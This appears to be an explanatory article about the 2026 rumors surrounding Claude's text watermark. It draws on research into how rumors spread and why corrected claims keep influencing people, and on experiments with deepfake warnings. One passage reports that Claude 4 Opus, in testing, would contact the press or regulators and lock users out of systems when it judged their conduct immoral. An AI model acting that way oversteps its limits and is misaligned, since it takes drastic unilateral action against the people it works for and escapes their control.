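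The marker in Claude Code and the text watermark are technically unrelated. The marker was in the text that a user's computer sent to Anthropic, while the watermark is in the text that Claude sends back. The marker is therefore no evidence that the watermark tracks anyone, but it does show that Anthropic once marked some users' requests without telling them. Developers could prove this because they could take apart the program on their own computers. Anthropic and its cloud partners apply the watermark on servers they run, so nobody outside can inspect it in the same way.

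### August 2026: three days without an explanation

Anthropic disclosed the text watermark in an update to a help page in the privacy and legal section of its support site, which Android Authority reported early on August 11. Anthropic wrote in the update that the mark would remain in copied text, but did not yet explain how anyone would detect it. It described the method and addressed whether the watermark could identify a user in a separate article on August 14, so people had to guess for three days. The early December version of the help page still covers neither point.

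Many people guessed that the marks were hidden characters, like those they had read about in 2025. Some of the other worries came from Anthropic's own wording. Its help page gave proofreading as an example of work that could leave a Claude mark on text someone else had written. Axios gave communications teams a similar warning on August 12. The software vendor Revolgy's blog post *Claude’s hidden AI watermark* describes people who used Claude only to proofread as the angriest group, and mentions that Forbes had covered a radio host among them. Anthropic gave its reassurance about light corrections only in the August 14 article, and the help page still lists proofreading as an example without that reassurance. Someone who carefully read only the help page would therefore still be more worried than the technology justifies.

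Favorable coverage also overstated the announcement. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* objected that reports were treating it as a broad milestone for AI transparency. Anthropic's plan did not cover audio or video, which Claude does not generate.

Reports were also unclear about when the watermark would start. On August 16, iClarified ran the headline *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), but the article's first sentence referred to "future Claude models". The headline was wrong, since Anthropic had written two days earlier that future models would carry the watermark and that older ones would get it over the coming months. People who thought the watermark had made Claude's writing worse that week were apparently judging text that had no watermark.

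### Removal tools that nobody could test

By August 13, a day before Anthropic explained its method, developers were offering software to remove the watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarizes a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, describes several new web tools and a project with more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark that signals interest in a project, and any user can add one without running the program.

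Nobody could have shown that these tools worked. To test one, a developer would need a watermarked text and a detector to check for the watermark before and after using the tool. Anthropic had not released a detector, and it said its watermarked models were still to come. Some developers also claimed that their tools handled marks from OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

Many of the tools stripped metadata from files or deleted hidden characters, which software does well. When Nemecek and colleagues combined several standard Unicode clean-up steps, their detector could no longer find a character-based watermark in any of the 40 language varieties they tested. But deleting hidden characters does not affect a watermark in the choice of words. Removing that kind requires rewriting the text, which Guillaume Meyer, who developed one of the removers, admitted his tool could not yet do.

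Without a detector, a user of such a tool couldn't tell that it had failed, because the text looks the same whether or not the tool works. SC Media also points to a security risk, because people were installing new, unvetted software to deal with a mark they couldn't see. Someone who relied on one of these tools to hide their use of Claude from a publisher or employer could have been worse off than someone who did nothing, because all they gained was false confidence.

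Anthropic's August 14 article answered questions the company had received, so it gives some idea of what people were asking. Besides hidden characters, they asked about cost, code, translations and tracing.

Anthropic's denial that it used hidden characters did not reach everyone. On August 17, Kowalski (2026), in *How to Detect AI Watermarks in ChatGPT and Claude Text*, told people who build software products to look for invisible Unicode characters. Checking for these characters can't detect Claude's watermark, but it is sensible before publishing anything, because a stray one can put a gap in the middle of a product name.

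### From August to December

Anthropic extended the watermark to its older models during the autumn. On November 10, its help page listed 18 models. Fourteen supported text watermarks in Anthropic's own products and through its cloud partners, although Amazon's service was due to finish adding a few of them only that day. The other four, all older models, had only part of the planned support. By December 3, the day after the legal grace period ended, those four had all the planned support, and Claude Opus 3 had joined the list, bringing it to 19. Every listed model now carries the text watermark in Anthropic's own products, so the headline that was wrong in August is now accurate, although the unusual settings can still make the mark unreliable on six older models.

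Anthropic only partly kept its promise about detection. On August 14 it wrote that it would "soon" offer a detection API, a service that other companies' software can call. The service was in private preview by November 10 and was still in private preview in early December. Anthropic says it plans to widen access but gives no date. Between November and December it also changed its description of eligible businesses from "enterprises" to "select enterprises".

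Law enforcement agencies are among the organizations that can apply. That may alarm people who fear tracking, though according to Anthropic, the police could not learn from a hit who had used Claude.

Researchers with access to the preview can properly test a removal tool. The tools' ordinary users still have to rely on the developers' claims.

Google had less to change than Anthropic because it was already watermarking Gemini's text. It announced in July 2026 that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice.

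OpenAI also signed the Code, but the newsletter God of Prompt reported in August that the company had been able to watermark ChatGPT's text for years without deploying the technology. The newsletter cited the Wall Street Journal's explanation that OpenAI worried about false positives and losing ground to competitors. OpenAI's help page describes signed metadata and Google's SynthID watermark for images, and the company offers a public tool that checks images and audio files.

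According to the newsletter, OpenAI updated a support page on August 2, 2026, to say that it aimed to "expand provenance signals to text models". If the quotation is accurate, it also suggests that the odd spaces in ChatGPT's text in 2025 were not a deliberate mark. OpenAI would be unlikely to have described marking text as a goal if it had been doing so deliberately since April 2025.

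## How rumors about safeguards form and spread

Between August 11 and August 14, 2026, Claude's users knew that its text would carry a mark but not how the mark worked, so they tried to work it out together. Social scientists have studied this kind of guessing for more than a century and still disagree about what a rumor is. Some treat it as an accurate report that gets garbled as it passes from person to person. In the encyclopedia article *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani instead describes it as an explanation that a group puts together when people want more news than official sources supply. According to *How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007), a critical history of the field, he called such rumors "improvised news" in a 1966 book that drew on his study of Japanese Americans in wartime internment camps.

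### Guessing together

The garbling view rests on laboratory experiments. In the best-known experiment, from the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings.

Rumors outside the laboratory can become more accurate as they spread. Shibutani cites a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War in which many rumors did. The soldiers checked what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped relying on people who had misled them. Claude's users had much less information to check rumors against during those three days.

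DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, treat a rumor as a kind of shared hypothesis that can also help people manage a threat. In the week after the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, people discussed several explanations, including a fine gasoline mist used by the Allies and, correctly, a bomb that released energy by splitting small particles.

The same two psychologists looked for this joint reasoning in fourteen rumors on early internet discussion groups. In *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet* (Bordia and Difonzo), they sorted people's statements by type and found that attempts to explain what was going on were the most common, at 29 percent. Typically, someone raised the rumor, people offered and debated information, and the discussion ended when they agreed or lost interest. The study covered only discussions with at least five statements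 over two days or more, so it left out rumors that people simply forwarded. Those may well be a larger share of what people see on social media today.

### What makes people pass a rumor on

In 1947 Allport and Postman summarized their view in a formula:

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence is. Because the formula multiplies i by a, it predicts no rumors if either is zero. For example, people would not spread rumors about a watermark they didn't care about or one whose workings everyone could see.

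The formula is a useful reminder of two conditions, but researchers have never shown that the relationship takes this exact form. Rosnow and Foster point out in *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip* that Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions rather than deriving it from data on rumors.

Importance has turned out to be the weaker of the two predictors of whether a rumor spreads. *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications* (Steele, Smith and McBroom, 1999) reviews conflicting findings, including some in which people were more inclined to pass on rumors they considered unimportant. This may be because people who spread a serious rumor risk being resented if it proves false.

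There is better evidence that ambiguity helps rumors spread. Bordia and DiFonzo's *Rumors during organizational change* describes a 1955 experiment in which researchers planted a rumor at a girls' school that someone had stolen examination papers. In some classes, they also had a girl called out of the room without explanation. The rumor spread nearly twice as fast among students who saw this as among those who did not.

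Silence from officials may have a similar effect. UCI News' *During crisis, exposure to conflicting information is linked to stress* describes a study of Twitter posts during a campus lockdown. People started and shared the most rumors during a 90-minute gap in communication from campus staff. The timing alone doesn't prove the silence caused the rumors, since those 90 minutes may also have been the most frightening.

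The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later proposed four factors in place of Allport and Postman's two: uncertainty, anxiety, personal involvement in the outcome, and credulity, meaning how far people believe the rumor. Anxiety was the main addition. *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission* reports an experiment with 24 college students. While waiting to take an oral test, half watched a classmate fail it and the other half looked over easy sample questions. The students who had watched the classmate fail repeated rumors more eagerly.

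In a larger study, Bordia and DiFonzo surveyed employees of a manufacturing division four times while it cut its workforce in half, asking how many rumors they had heard in the past month and how many they had passed on. In every survey, more anxious and uncertain employees passed on a larger share of the rumors they had heard. Anxiety and uncertainty peaked just before the company announced the layoffs and then fell, even though the announcement was bad news. The employees with the most to fear had presumably left by the last survey, which came after the layoffs, but the fall began before anyone lost a job. If AI users react similarly, a company may harm itself less by announcing an unwelcome fact early, such as the lack of an off switch, than by leaving people to guess.

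Pezzo and Beckstead note in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission* that earlier studies generally linked spreading a rumor to anxiety about it, but less consistently to belief in it, and that there were few such studies. Steele and colleagues report that people weigh whether a rumor is true mainly when they are moderately anxious. Very anxious people pass it on whether or not it seems true, and people with little anxiety don't examine it closely. The number of people who share a claim about a watermark is therefore a poor measure of how many believe it.

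Involvement affects who hears a rumor as well as who repeats it. Shibutani cites a 1948 study of a housing project where a rumor spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62 percent had heard it, compared with 28 percent of the others. Some of that gap may reflect that parents of small children talk to each other. Rumors about the watermark probably also reached a larger share of people who sell their writing, since it matters more to them than to people who use Claude to plan dinner.

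Donovan argues that people often create the ambiguity behind rumors themselves, which challenges the assumption in most of this research that rumors arise from a lack of information. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney had died three years earlier and that a lookalike had replaced him. Information was plentiful, and McCartney was alive to deny it, but believers distrusted the official account, and debunking only reinforced the claim of a cover-up.

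Both accounts fit part of the watermark dispute. Until August 14, details were missing. After that, people were mostly unsure whether to believe Anthropic's explanation. Their doubt had some basis, since the company had admitted to the hidden marker in Claude Code only weeks earlier.

### A model of how far a rumor reaches

In the 1960s the mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall used the mathematics of epidemics to build a model that predicts how many people a rumor will reach. It divides a population into people who have not heard the rumor, people who are spreading it, and people who have heard it but stopped spreading it.

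One person starts the rumor and contacts others at random. Anyone who hears it for the first time starts spreading it too. When a spreader contacts someone who already knows the rumor, the spreader decides it is old news and stops. The process ends when no spreaders are left. In Daley and Kendall's version, if two spreaders meet, both stop. In a later version, only the one who made the contact stops, which makes the counting easier and gives the same answer for a large population.

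Suppose that N people live in a town and that a share t of them never hears the rumor. The other N(1 − t) people each heard it through one successful call. Each of them later made one wasted call, to someone who already knew, and then stopped. That makes 2N(1 − t) calls altogether. If the callers choose people at random, the chance that a particular person receives none of these calls is about exp(−2(1 − t)). That chance must equal the share of people who never hear the rumor, so

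t = exp(−2(1 − t))

One solution is t = 1, which describes a rumor that never gets started. The other is about 0.203, which means that in this simplest form of the model, about 20 percent of people never hear the rumor. The number of active spreaders peaks when half the population has heard it, because after that a call is more likely to silence a spreader than to recruit a new one.

The result depends heavily on how quickly people stop spreading the rumor. If spreaders have only a 50 percent chance of giving up after each wasted call, they make two wasted calls on average, the 2 in the equation becomes a 3, and only about 6 percent of people never hear the rumor.

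In the model, whether a rumor is true doesn't affect how far it spreads. A false claim that the watermark contains hidden characters would reach the same share of people as a true claim that users can't switch the watermark off. Nobody in the model doubts the rumor, checks it or changes it, and someone who repeats it as a joke counts as a spreader. The rumor also spreads through random contact between individuals, whereas many people heard about Claude's watermark from headlines that reached thousands of readers at once. The 20 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for any real dispute about AI.

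The model still shows that a rumor can die out without anyone refuting it. Spreaders stop because everyone they talk to has already heard it, and they may go on believing it. A drop in posts about tracking therefore doesn't show that people have stopped suspecting it.

A denial can miss people in the same way. If it spread by the same rules as the rumor but independently of it, it too would fail to reach 20 percent of the town. About 16 percent of the town would then hear the rumor but never the denial.

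### Real evidence, wrongly explained

Many rumors begin with something people really saw. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) gives the example of American drivers in the early nuclear age who found small pits in their windshields and blamed nuclear fallout. Ordinary driving causes these pits, but most drivers never look for them until someone suggests it. The odd spaces in ChatGPT's text in 2025, which were rumored to be a watermark, were also real, but they probably weren't a watermark. Someone who checked only whether the pits or the spaces existed would have concluded that the rumor was true.

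Two other rumors about AI companies started in a similar way, one from a test result and the other from a rule, though neither was about a hidden mark.

The claim that Claude reports its users to the authorities came from a post by an Anthropic employee. In May 2025, the alignment researcher Sam Bowman wrote on X that if the new Claude 4 Opus model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would "use command-line tools to contact the press, contact regulators", try to lock the user out of systems, or do all of these. BGR reported that people were upset by what they saw as Claude's tendency to "rat".

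Bowman deleted the post, saying that others were taking it out of context. He explained that the behavior had appeared in testing environments, was not a new feature, and was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* had also called the behavior a "feature" but later corrected this, because nobody had intentionally designed it.

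The rumor was therefore wrong about ordinary chats, but it was based on something the model had done in tests. A chatbot that can only write replies cannot contact a regulator. A program such as Claude Code, which can run commands on a user's computer, could more easily do so, so its users have to rely more on Anthropic's account of how the tests differed from normal work.

The information in this case came early and from someone who worked on the model, so the case does not fit the idea that rumors fill an official silence. Bowman's post didn't mention that all this had happened in tests, which was the condition readers most needed to know. Allport and Postman's subjects lost details because they forgot them, but people online can copy a post word for word, so any context missing from the original is also missing from the copies.

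The November 2025 rumor that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice also began with a real document. On October 29, OpenAI updated its usage policies, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, as quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice*. The betting platform Kalshi then wrote in a since-deleted post that "ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice", according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban*.

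The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found that earlier versions of OpenAI's policy already had a line about advice that requires a license. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the October update created one set of policies for all the company's products. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behavior had not changed.

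People had mistaken a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with ChatGPT, for a limit on the software itself. Such a policy can forbid a business from selling ChatGPT's answers as a doctor's opinion without stopping ChatGPT from answering questions about symptoms. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request nearly three weeks after the update.

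Unlike the claims about Claude's watermark, this rumor was easy to test, since anyone with access to ChatGPT could have asked it a legal question. It still spread on Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, because making a safeguard easier to check helps only if people check it. Fact Crescendo (2025) found that many posts cited screenshots of supposedly blocked queries. Even a real screenshot of one refusal wouldn't show that a company had banned a whole subject, because chatbots refuse some requests for other reasons.

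The same rumor also appealed to people with opposite interests, so anxiety cannot fully explain it. DiFonzo and Bordia distinguish dread rumors, about events people fear, from wish rumors, about events they hope for. A ban would have been bad news for someone who used ChatGPT because they couldn't afford a lawyer, but Bloomberg Government reported that some lawyers celebrated the rumored ban.

### Why hidden safeguards attract rumors

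A text watermark meets most of the conditions that researchers associate with rumors. It is invisible, and Anthropic keeps many of its details secret. Its possible consequences are personal, since a writer might lose a client or a student might be accused of cheating. Rumor research offers a plausible explanation of the dispute, but none of the studies involved AI safeguards, and nobody has measured how anxious or uncertain Claude's users were in August.

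Timing is the condition a company can most easily change. Starbird (2016), writing about rumors on Twitter, notes that scholars expect rumors when official information is missing or late. By the time Anthropic explained its watermark, developers were already offering tools to remove it. Anthropic could have published the explanation with the announcement without any new technology, though this would not have settled the suspicion of tracking.

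Nemecek and colleagues argue that it is rational for users to assume the worst when they can't verify a company's claims. That is reasonable when trusting a false claim would do much more harm than doubting a true one. A journalist protecting a source loses little by assuming that a watermark might identify her and using another tool. The argument is less convincing as a reason to tell other people that the watermark does identify users. Donovan found people using the same reasoning to defend false warnings about abductions. They said that a warning might keep someone safe even if the story was untrue, and they treated doubters as uncaring. A warning about covert tracking is similarly easy to pass on, and sharing it can feel like doing a friend a favor.

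Some rumors about hidden measures are worth spreading. In American Scientist's version of *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird say that rumors can be especially valuable when official sources have a reason to hide something, and that wrongly labeling a valid claim as false damages trust in the authorities. The suspicion about Claude Code turned out to be valid, and a company or fact-checker that had dismissed it before anyone read the code would have been wrong.

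### How contradictory rumors share a thread

People often spread incompatible rumors while they are still comparing explanations. In the early 1990s, General Motors announced that it would close a plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, but left many details unexplained. DiFonzo and Bordia recount rumors among the workers that the plant would stay open to build the Saturn, that it would build the next Chevrolet Monte Carlo, and that the Japanese would take it over. The workers could consider all three stories until they learned something that ruled one out.

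The claims that Claude's watermark was easy to remove and that it was permanent could have coexisted because nobody had a detector to test either one. People could also draw on existing ideas for both. The claim of easy removal overlapped with a reason OpenAI gave in 2024 for not releasing its own text watermark, Nemecek and colleagues note. The fear of permanence fits what people know about marks used to trace leaks.

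Nemecek and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people used whichever claim suited their argument. Someone already opposed to the watermark could tell a person who called it helpful that it was easy to remove, and tell a person who called it harmless that it was permanent.

The contradictory claims may also have come from different people who never tried to resolve them. A study of the McCartney rumor that Donovan discusses found that believers and skeptics withdrew into fixed camps instead of working toward a shared explanation. Two camps of watermark critics could do the same in a long online thread, especially if neither cared much about correcting someone who also disliked the watermark.

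To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to follow individual accounts through the August threads and count how many made both claims. If most people made only one, a plain statement of how much rewriting removes the watermark could correct both groups. If many people switched between the two claims, the same statement would probably change few minds, because they objected to the watermark itself.

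## Why a corrected claim keeps influencing people

A plain statement of the facts can change what people say they believe without stopping them from acting on the old belief. A writer might accept that Claude's watermark contains no hidden characters and still run her next article through a tool that deletes them. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they are told it is false. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented news stories, and much of it from a single story about a fire.

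### The warehouse fire

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that a closet had contained carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message from the police retracted this, saying the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

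The students then answered questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but students who had read the retracted message mentioned the paint and gas more often. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, put the difference at 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. They replicated the effect with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four suggested answers to each question instead of writing their own.

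Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, scored open answers to six inference questions, giving one point to each answer that stated or strongly implied that the paint or gas had contributed to the fire. "Exploding gas cylinders" would earn a point, but a remark that the warehouse held a lot of flammable things would not, because that could refer to the paper in any stationery warehouse.

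Suppose that readers who never see a retraction average 6 references to the false cause, readers who see one average 3, and controls who never read the false claim average 1. The controls' score matters because some people will think of gas cylinders without any prompting. The share of the influence that remains after the retraction is

(corrected − control) / (uncorrected − control) = (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 40 percent

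This calculation needs all three groups, but many experiments have only two. Researchers who leave out the uncorrected readers can show that some influence remains but not what share. If the controls are missing instead, researchers can show that the retraction helped but not whether any influence remains.

In a later experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, a control group read only the retraction, which mentioned the reported paint and gas. This group mentioned paint and gas as often as readers who saw both the claim and its retraction. Connor Desai and Reimers still interpreted the result as continued influence, because the retraction alone could have given people the idea. Laurent and colleagues object that people may have thought of it unprompted, and that the retraction may have worked.

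The same problem would arise with watermarks. The word "watermark" already suggests tracing to many people, so some would mention tracking even if they had never heard the rumor. A survey taken after a denial would exaggerate the rumor's remaining influence if it counted every mention of tracking.

### How much influence remains on average

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, correction did not quite eliminate the effect of the false claim. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just reached statistical significance. The original fire experiment is therefore a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

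Results also varied widely around this average. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had made the false claim. They worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed. If the same holds for AI safeguards, a blogger who told readers to search Claude's text for invisible characters is better placed to correct that advice than Anthropic is. The three days of guessing in August 2026 would also have made Anthropic's later explanation less effective.

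In a newer meta-analysis of false claims about science, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín (2023) came to a much more pessimistic conclusion, that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attribute this result to pooling two different quantities: how far a correction moves people away from the false claim, which counts as positive, and how far corrected people still are from people who never heard the claim, which counts as negative.

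In the fire example, the retraction cut references from 6 to 3, an improvement of 3, but left corrected readers 2 above the controls. Averaging +3 and −2 gives 0.5, which looks like almost no effect even though the retraction removed 60 percent of the influence.

In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated the two quantities in the same data. Corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and corrected people remained 0.39 standard deviations from the baseline. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend pooling the two quantities, partly because only 28 percent of the experiments measured both. But they also report a correction effect of 0.39 and write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the headline number means, and both sides' figures show that corrections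 partly work.

Simmons's two averages would imply that about 45 percent of the original influence remained (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.48)). This is a rough guess, because the averages come largely from different experiments. Simmons himself advises against citing them, since the studies differ too much for an average to be meaningful. There is no standard percentage to apply to a rumor about watermarks.

### Four explanations and the evidence for each

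Johnson and Seifert propose that a retraction leaves a gap. As people read, they build a mental model of the event in which the gas cylinders explain the explosions. Without the cylinders, the model has no cause for the explosions, and people may prefer a discredited explanation to none. If so, a replacement cause should help more than a bare denial, and Johnson and Seifert found that supplying one reduced the retracted claim's influence.

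The replication by Connor Desai and Reimers is less clear. They gave some readers a retraction and a message suggesting arson, and others only the retraction. Both groups mentioned paint and gas less than uncorrected readers did, but the experiment could not show whether the arson message made a further difference. With 25 people in one group and 21 in the other, it would probably have missed a modest benefit.

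The gap explanation also implies that a retraction should work better when nothing depends on the false claim. Across three experiments, *Did he or didn't he?* found no conclusive evidence that retracted claims about a person still affected how much people liked him or what they inferred about him. It is easier to keep an overall impression of someone without one fact than to explain a fire without its cause. But the estimate for inferences was uncertain enough to allow a moderate effect, so this is weak support for the explanation.

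Another explanation is that people remember the false claim more easily than its retraction. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people update their beliefs very well right after a correction but rarely sustain the change, and that forgetting predicts who returns to the false belief. But forgetting can't explain the whole effect. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) reports that the effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well. Failed retrieval probably explains relapse after weeks better than it explains mistakes made minutes after reading.

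People may also remember both messages without connecting them. They know that the police sent a second message but haven't used it to revise the story. One proposed explanation is that they have already drawn many conclusions from the false claim and can't find and revise them all. Johnson and Seifert tested this by retracting the claim immediately for some readers and later for others. Readers who got the immediate retraction had less to revise, but they relied on the false claim just as much. By contrast, Walter and Tukachinsky found that delay weakens corrections, although a delay of days may matter even if a delay of a few messages does not.

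In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading short news articles, looking for signs that they were updating their understanding. Readers put extra effort into passages that corrected an earlier claim. They read faster overall when the correction restated the original claim before rejecting it, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the reminder helped them integrate the claim and the correction. Better readers also benefited more from corrections. These results suggest that updating takes effort and that restating the original claim can make it easier. If the difficulty lay mainly in holding both versions in mind at once, people with more working memory should be less influenced by a claim after it is corrected, but Wong and colleagues describe earlier studies of that link as mixed.

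The remaining explanation is reasonable doubt about whoever issues the retraction. A reader who thinks the second police message has an 80 percent chance of being right still gives the gas cylinders a 20 percent chance. If no other specific cause seems more likely, gas cylinders are still her best guess, and naming them counts as a full point under the usual scoring. A small, reasonable doubt can therefore look like a large failure to accept the correction. The ten-point method that Laurent and colleagues used partly avoids this problem because a reader can assign two points to the cylinders and spread the rest.

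If doubt came from not knowing how the false claim arose, explaining its origin should help. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested this with 365 Americans who read the fire story as a series of tweets. Some saw no correction, some saw a plain one, and others saw one that also explained the false report as either an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced references to paint and gas, but the study found no evidence that either explanation made the correction more effective. A second experiment gave the same result.

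The gap explanation accounts for this fairly well, because knowing that someone lied about the gas cylinders still doesn't tell a reader what exploded. The second experiment also used a new story about a van crash. Although the story had the same structure, the continued influence effect was much weaker. Conclusions drawn mainly from the warehouse fire may therefore not apply even to other invented accidents.

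Except for reasonable doubt, these explanations all treat the effect as involuntary. *To be continued*, a preprint covering six experiments with 1,446 participants, suggests that people often rely on a retracted claim knowingly. Many participants recognized the claim as misleading but used it anyway, saying that it was relevant or explained the event. This fits the gap explanation but also raises a doubt about the method. Someone asked to explain a fictional fire may treat the question as a puzzle and use whatever information is available without believing it.

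*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports online experiments in which false stories influenced people's beliefs after they knew the stories were false, even though they were paid for accuracy. False numbers had little or no such influence. The stories' influence disappeared when they were replaced with more neutral versions, so the positive or negative tone seems to matter a great deal. Participants also reported imagining the events more when they were given a story. An invented account of a journalist whose source was exposed by a watermark might therefore keep influencing people after it is retracted, while an invented detection rate of 99 percent might not. The experiments were not about AI safeguards, so this is an extrapolation.

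### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A label on AI-generated video is a safeguard, and the EU AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether such a disclosure stops a fake video from influencing people. Its three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants and preregistered hypotheses.

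The first two experiments used a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit taking a bribe. The researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

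The second experiment added unwarned viewers, a real video of an actor giving the same confession, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third experiment, which had no control group, used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Share who found the person guilty because of the video |
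|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deepfake with specific warning | 0.87 | 53% |
| 1 | Confession drowned out | −0.40 | 12% |
| 2 | Deepfake without warning | 2.14 | 86% |
| 2 | Deepfake with general warning | 0.73 | 63% |
| 2 | Deepfake with specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| 2 | Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10% |
| 3 | Real video without warning | 2.00 | 83% |
| 3 | Deepfake with specific warning | 1.04 | 56% |

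Only the second experiment has the three groups needed to calculate how much influence remained. With the specific warning, about 37 percent of the video's effect on guilt ratings remained [(0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29)]. Measured by the share of people who relied on the video, 48 percent remained. Both figures are imprecise because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. Still, the warning clearly removed some but not all of the effect.

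Some of these people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 54 percent of them still found Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The figure was 45 percent in the second experiment, combining people who had seen either warning, and 50 percent in the third.

This result is hard to reconcile with most explanations for continued influence. The warning came before the video, so participants never had to revise a story they had already accepted. Those who called the video a deepfake had neither forgotten nor doubted that it was fake. Rejecting the video could still have left a gap, because it was nearly all they knew about Carter. Many of them, however, had not simply trusted the warning. In the first experiment, 62 percent of those who thought the video was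 fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only 42 percent mentioned the warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a weakness in their experiments. Carter is fictional, and participants were judging him on a video that was fake even within the fiction. Some may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty even though the film is made up. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky do not rule it out. People who wonder whether a watermark identifies them have a personal stake in the answer, so they may think harder about what the evidence shows.

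The general warning that fakes exist did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. It also made people discount genuine evidence, lowering guilt ratings for the real video from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026) reported two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely false. As in the earlier experiments, the warning reduced the video's influence but did not eliminate it.

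The researchers also tried to make the witness less believable, expecting this to strengthen the warning. In the first experiment, they gave her an Indian accent instead of a British one because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Participants found her more convincing with the Indian accent, perhaps because British listeners notice flaws in a synthetic British voice more easily. The accent did not affect how well the warning worked.

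In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the accuser either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings, but the warning then had less effect than when she was introduced as a doctor. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the video's influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants kept relying on the accusation because they had no other information about who the driver was.

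Some of the remaining influence may have been reasonable. The warning described the content only as "likely" to be false, so the accusation could still have been true, and the politician was the only suspect anyone had named. A warning that identified another driver would have tested the gap explanation directly.

### A replacement for "the watermark identifies me"

None of these experiments measured beliefs about an AI safeguard. The deepfake studies come closest, but they measured how a label affects people's judgment of a bribe or a car crash, not what people believe about the label. Any advice for Claude's watermark therefore relies on an analogy that fits some rumors better than others.

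The belief that the watermark contains hidden characters resembles the belief in gas cylinders. It explains how the mark works, and the true explanation rules it out. A correction that says only that there are no hidden characters leaves people wondering where the mark is. Telling them that the mark lies in the choice of words replaces the old explanation and lets them see why deleting characters would achieve nothing.

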